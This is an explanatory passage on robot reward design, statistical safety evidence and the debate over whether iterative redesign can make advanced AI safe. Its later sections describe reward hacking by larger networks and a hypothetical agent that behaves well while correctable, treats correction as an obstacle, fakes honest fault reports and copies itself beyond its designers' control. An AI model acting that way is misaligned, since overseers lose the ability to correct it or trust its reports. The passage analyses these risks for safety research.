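| What is guaranteed | No particular contact rate; the best policy trades contacts for reward at the stated price | An average rate in the training surroundings, if training succeeds | No unsafe action at any step, if the model is right |
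| How it fails | Too low, and contacts pay; too high, and the robot stands still | The rate swings around the limit, or a few people suffer most of the contacts | A wrong model lets contacts through, or the policy comes to rely on the filter |

A designer can combine a separate check, a constraint and a penalty. A delivery robot, for example, could have a filter that limits its speed near people, a constraint on the contact rate and a penalty that rises with the force of contact. The filter would act on each step, while the constraint would limit the contacts that the filter fails to prevent. None of the three covers a harm that nobody has thought to measure.

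### Tasks that no reward can express

Some requirements cannot be expressed as a reward function. Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) for rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. One of their examples is a robot on a grid that may choose any direction but must always move in that direction. If the state records only the robot's position, no such reward makes all the acceptable policies optimal and every other policy worse.

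A version with the delivery robot shows why. The robot meets two people in turn and must pass both on the left or both on the right. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for passing the first person on the left and on the right, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards for the second. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, V, then

L₁ + L₂ = V and R₁ + R₂ = V

so (L₁ + R₂) + (R₁ + L₂) = 2V

The two sums in brackets are the returns for switching sides. Neither can exceed V, so both must equal V, which means that switching sides earns the same return under this reward function as keeping to one side.

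The designer can solve this case by adding the side of the first pass to the state and penalising a switch. Knowing in advance which parts of the past a safety rule will need is harder. A rate limit causes a related difficulty. The best policy under the constraint squeezes past one group in twenty, but no fixed contact penalty makes that the only best policy. At a penalty of about 23.3, squeezing past and waiting are equally good, and at any other penalty the best policy is either always to squeeze past or always to wait.

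Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that constructs a suitable reward for a small, fully known environment or determines that none exists. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who keeps revising one reward function for several buildings may therefore be looking for a function that doesn't exist. Wrong weights and missing terms were more common problems, though, in the published robot rewards described so far.

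### Who should set the acceptable risk

All three methods require people to decide how much risk is acceptable, because the learning algorithm can't. Knox and colleagues argue that a reward function should reflect the interests of the people it affects. For a self-driving car, these include passengers, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents and regulators, and the weight given to each group's interests may differ from place to place. Gu and colleagues add that people with different values may give a robot conflicting signals, which it then has to balance.

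The people the delivery robot might hurt in the corridor are often not the ones waiting for parcels. The designer and the building's owner both gain from faster deliveries, so neither should set the safety limit alone. People who use the corridor, including those whom a light knock could injure, should have a say, and any legal limits come first.

Most of these people could judge a contact rate but not a penalty of 200,000 points. If the robot makes 200 trips a day, a limit of 0.01 contacts per trip allows two contacts a day, and a limit of one in 10,000 trips allows one every 50 days. The designer can show them these figures along with the expected force of a contact and the number of late parcels at each limit. Once people have agreed on a limit, the designer should not relax it just because the robot has trouble learning to meet it.

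## What observing behaviour cannot show

Once people have agreed on a contact limit, the designer has to show that the delivery robot meets it. Suppose the limit is one contact in 10,000 trips, and the robot makes 500 test trips with its latest policy without touching anyone. That record doesn't show that the robot meets the limit, because a robot that touches somebody on one trip in 200 would have an 8% chance of achieving it.

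### Evidence from clean trips

If the robot touches somebody on a fraction p of its trips, and each trip is independent of the others, the chance of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates it is

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 200 trips a day, the delivery robot would need this long:

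| Clean trips | 95% upper bound on the contact rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 in 167 | 2.5 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 150 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 4 years |

A single contact raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the robot would need about 47,000 trips. A good robot can also fail through bad luck, since one that is ten times safer than the limit still has a 26% chance of touching somebody at least once in 30,000 trips.

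The bound averages over everyone in the corridor. If a person who walks with a stick is there on 1% of trips, 30,000 clean trips include only about 300 encounters with that person, so the upper bound for each of those encounters is 1%. The count also covers only what the designer can detect, and video may not show how hard a robot presses.

For cars, the numbers are much larger. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on the report, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take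 about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A larger fleet would cover the distance sooner, but it would expose the public to the risk while the evidence was still being gathered. At the same speed, 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year would take less than six months. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, points out that the report is about what evidence could justify mass operation in the first place. Similarly, 100 delivery robots could make 30,000 trips in a day and a half, but if their true contact rate were 1 in 100, they would touch about 300 people.

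### Evidence after a change

The calculation assumes that the robot and its surroundings stay the same. When the delivery robot's designer raised one penalty, contacts fell from 24 to 4 per 500 trips, so one version's record is little evidence of how the next will behave. Even a second training run on the same reward function produces a different policy. A designer who revises the reward after 20,000 trips without a contact therefore has to start counting again, unless there is a good argument that the change could not have made contacts more likely.

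Strigini adds that how confident a designer can be after a clean record depends heavily on how confident they were before it. Suppose the robot touches somebody on either 1 trip in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. After 3,000 clean trips, a designer who was 90% sure of the lower rate can be over 99% sure, while one who was 10% sure can be only 68% sure. That initial confidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a braking test or a check of the reward function.

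A simulator can run the 30,000 trips quickly. Even if every trip lasted the full two minutes, they would total 36 million steps, which the simulator that Naik and colleagues used for their four-legged robot could run in about two minutes. But the resulting bound applies only to contacts with simulated people. If real people step aside less often, more simulated trips will not reveal it.

Searching for hard cases also saves real trips. If the designer has good reason to think that contacts happen only when somebody turns back suddenly, which happens on 1 trip in 100, the designer can stage that encounter with padded dummies. After 300 encounters without contact, the upper bound on the contact rate is 1% per encounter, or 1 in 10,000 trips. This takes a hundredth as many trials as testing on ordinary trips, but the bound doubles if people turn back twice as often as the designer thinks, and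 it is wrong if contacts also happen in a situation that nobody staged.

### More capable learners

A reward function can also pass every test with one learner and fail with a better one. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this in four simulated environments. They wrote nine flawed reward functions, each paired with a "true reward" that serves as the task metric. They then trained neural networks of different sizes on the flawed rewards, with the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest:

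| Task | Flaw in the written reward | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No harmful fall |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Fell suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Fell suddenly |
| Epidemic rules | Too little weight on health | No harmful fall |
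| Epidemic rules | No term for political cost | Fell suddenly |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No harmful fall |
| Video game | A penalty for shooting | No harmful fall |
| Insulin doses | Health risk in place of cost | Fell, but not suddenly |

In the third task, the policy controls a car that has to join a motorway from a slip road. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. An invented example shows why this increases the reward. If all 20 cars drive at 28 metres per second after a merge, their average speed is 28. If one car stops and the other 19 drive at 30, the average is 28.5, even though the stopped car never joins the motorway.

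Training time and precision of control, as well as network size, could affect the true reward. In the video game, the reward with too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as the networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose along with the written one and then fell. In the traffic task, finer control over the car's acceleration lowered the true reward while the written reward stayed about the same.

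Pan and colleagues also measured how closely the two rewards agreed over 30 attempts by each policy. The correlation was usually positive, even when the policy exploited the flaw. It was higher for policies that had completed less than 1% of their training than for fully trained ones. A designer who compares the return with the task metric early in training will therefore tend to see them agree.

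Some of these cases are more convincing than others. The larger networks that chose insulin doses reduced the patient's health risk, and they count as failures only because the true reward was the cost of treatment. Many patients would prefer the larger networks. In the epidemic task, the larger network kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low, but it acted before the public could see a reason. The traffic results depend less on a debatable choice of true reward.

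The researchers also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their three detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a policy that people had already approved. A detector guessing at random would rank a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 50% of the time. The best result on any task was 89%, but each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

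#### Later findings

*SpecBench* (2026) gave language-model coding agents a written specification and a set of visible tests, then checked their programs with hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, but they all did worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger agents.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a coding agent can read the specification, and a stronger agent is better at working out what the tests are for. The traffic policies had no description of the task, so greater ability could only help them raise the written reward. The same is true of most of the robots described so far. Both results support keeping some tests out of the redesign loop, because the visible tests in *SpecBench* could not distinguish good programs from bad ones.

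A flawed score does not always lead to reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a single number can correctly rank everything that matters for a particular task. But training can make a rare error common, as it did with the arm that opened the wrong drawer. The effects can also spread to other tasks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) cites studies in which language models trained on exploitable coding tasks later misbehaved on tasks far from coding.

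#### Rewards approved after short runs

Version 1 of the delivery robot's reward shows the risk of approving a reward function after short training runs. A robot with little training might learn only to drive forwards, so its return and its deliveries would rise together, and the designer would approve the reward. With more training, the robot could discover that shuttling back and forth earns a higher return.

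A reward function that works in short training runs with a small network may fail under other conditions, as may one overfitted to a single learning algorithm. The designer can reduce this risk by training a larger network for longer than the final robot will need and measuring the task metric throughout. If the metric falls while the return rises, the reward function has a flaw that the short runs did not expose. A steady metric is weaker evidence that the reward function is sound, because four of the nine rewards in Pan and colleagues' study failed suddenly, and a flaw might first appear with the next larger network.

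### Whether the redesign loop can fail altogether

A wider dispute concerns agents far more capable than any robot described so far. These agents, which do not yet work as robots in corridors, would make plans lasting months, act with little supervision, and understand that people might modify them. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about whether repeated testing and correction could make such agents safe.

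Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, argues that researchers should concentrate on the ways repeated redesign might fail for advanced AI. If it works as well as it does in most engineering, he thinks ordinary commercial pressure will probably lead companies to solve the alignment problem. Two ways it might fail were already well known, a sudden jump in ability and an agent that behaves well in order to deceive its makers, and he adds several that require neither.

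Correction can hide problems. If a software company pays its programmers to reduce the number of error messages, they can remove the messages without fixing the errors. Nobody has to intend this, because any change that lowers the count will be rewarded. Training on human judgement has the same weakness, as with the gripper that only appeared to hold its object. Suppose the delivery robot's designer penalised only contacts that a camera recorded. A revision that moved all the contacts to a corner the camera couldn't see would look just as good as one that prevented them.

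People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works as promised, but nobody thought to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people over decades in ways that no laboratory test of an engine would have revealed.

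His last reason is that trial and error needs a measure of success. Someone can test which messages persuade voters, but counting votes does not show whether those voters made better decisions. People who are still working out what they want from an AI cannot settle that by testing.

A commenter on the essay objected that iteration can work to different degrees, and that a method that fixes some problems while hiding others might still be enough. Wentworth replied that companies will fix the visible problems anyway, so extra research on them adds little. He also put the probability that iteration fails for highly capable AI close to 1. His examples establish that testing can miss a serious problem, but to justify a probability that high, he would also need to show that almost no practical way of testing would catch the problem in time.

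### Correcting the reward through experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, are more hopeful about correction. They expect future agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions over months or years, and they propose a reward function that also learns. A neural network would combine measurements from the world according to the user's goal, which for "improve my fitness" might be heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The network would then change how it combines them based on the user's satisfaction.

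The agent thus learns to increase the current reward, while the reward function changes to increase the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton argue that people could often correct a bad reward gradually in this way. If an AI were set to turn all the Earth's resources into paperclips, they suggest, signs of human concern could change its reward long before it did so. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

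Critics of the proposal accept that this kind of correction works today. Their argument is about what happens when the agent can foresee it:

1. Training gives the agent a goal that differs from the intended one.
2. The agent understands that its designers will change it if they notice.
3. A change would prevent it from achieving its current goal, so its best plan avoids one.
4. It behaves well while people can still correct it, and pursues its own goal once they no longer can.

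The agent treats a correction as an obstacle to plan around, just as a navigation planner treats a closed door. It doesn't need a separate goal of deceiving anyone to do this.

The critics argue that user feedback does not remove the problem, because an agent could raise a user's reported satisfaction by pressuring or misleading the user. Adjusting the mixture of measurements helps only if some mixture leads to safe behaviour. A correction can also come too late. If an agent has already copied itself to computers that its designers do not control, lowering the reward for doing so will not remove the copy.

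This would also make clean tests uninformative. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has the wrong goal. If an agent with the wrong goal misbehaved on 1% of tests, 300 clean tests would lower that probability to about 5%. If it instead behaved well on every test because it foresaw that misbehaviour would be corrected, the probability would stay at 50% however many tests it passed. The rule of 3/n also fails here, because it assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use.

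### Replies in favour of iteration

The strongest reply is that people can influence whether iteration works. They can contain an agent, limit its abilities, test weaker versions first and inspect its internal computations. They can also keep some tests secret, never train against them, and stop the project if an agent fails one. To be certain that iteration will fail, someone would have to show that no combination of these measures could help.

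One of Wentworth's concerns, that repeated revision selects for faults the tests miss, has a known statistical remedy, which is to make the tests stricter as the number of revisions grows. Suppose a designer tries 20 versions of the delivery robot, each with a true contact rate of 1 in 10,000 trips. If the test requires 30,000 clean trips, each version has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Doubling the requirement to 60,000 clean trips lowers that chance to about 5%. Stricter tests make it less likely that a faulty version passes by luck, but they don't help with a fault that no test can detect.

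Supporters of iteration also point out that scientists have rarely solved a major problem without experiments, and that errors accumulate in long chains of reasoning when nobody checks them against the world. So even if iteration will probably fail with very capable agents, it may still offer a better chance than trying to get the design right at the first attempt. People can also learn a lot from experiments before the critical case, by testing the parts of a system separately or running a complete agent at reduced speed and ability.

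In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, Max Harms addresses Wentworth's reasons one by one. He imagines an AI about as capable as a thousand very clever people. Its makers can read its reasoning and control how many copies run, and they have imperfectly trained it to accept correction and report its own faults. He argues that such an agent would help find the remaining problems. He compares testing it to testing a student's algebra, where any one answer could be a trick, but harder questions, essays and a test in an empty room all add evidence.

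Harms roughly estimates the chance of disaster at 25% from a sudden jump in ability, 50% from deception and 70% from confusion about the goal. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He says his estimates are intuitions, and he considers the attempt reckless. He disagrees with Wentworth about whether anybody can know in advance that it would fail.

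In a reply to the essay, Wentworth says that training rewards only what the agent outputs, so it can reward a report that sounds like an honest search for faults but not directly reward the search. He expects fake reports to be easier to produce than real ones and hard to tell from them. He adds that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related, so the result may not even point them in the right direction.

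### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides differ on several questions that experiments could at least partly answer:

| Question | If iteration fails | If iteration works | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does good behaviour in tests reveal an agent's goal? | The agent can produce the same behaviour with a different goal | Varied tests and internal inspection expose the difference | Give agents known hidden goals and see how often testers who were not told can find them |
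| Do dangerous abilities appear gradually? | A jump leaves no time to respond | People notice early signs and stop | Predict a larger agent's behaviour from smaller ones, then train it and compare |
| Do corrections still work in more capable agents? | They teach the agent to hide the fault | They carry over, or fail visibly | Apply the same correction at several levels of ability and use tests kept out of training |
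| Do people know what to look for? | The worst harms are ones that nobody measured | Wider testing finds them in time | Count the harms found only after release and ask whether earlier tests could have revealed them |

The traffic experiment gives mixed evidence on the second question. The change in behaviour was sudden, which supports the pessimists, but anyone who measured commuting time could see it at once, because the policy did not hide the car on the slip road. The policy had no model of its designers and no incentive to hide anything.

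An agent that does have such a model could be hard to study safely, so most of the evidence will have to come from weaker agents. If testers often miss a goal hidden in a weak agent, they have little reason to trust the same tests on a strong one. Even if they always find it, they have learned only that the tests work up to that level of ability, and they still have to decide how much more capable the next agent should be.
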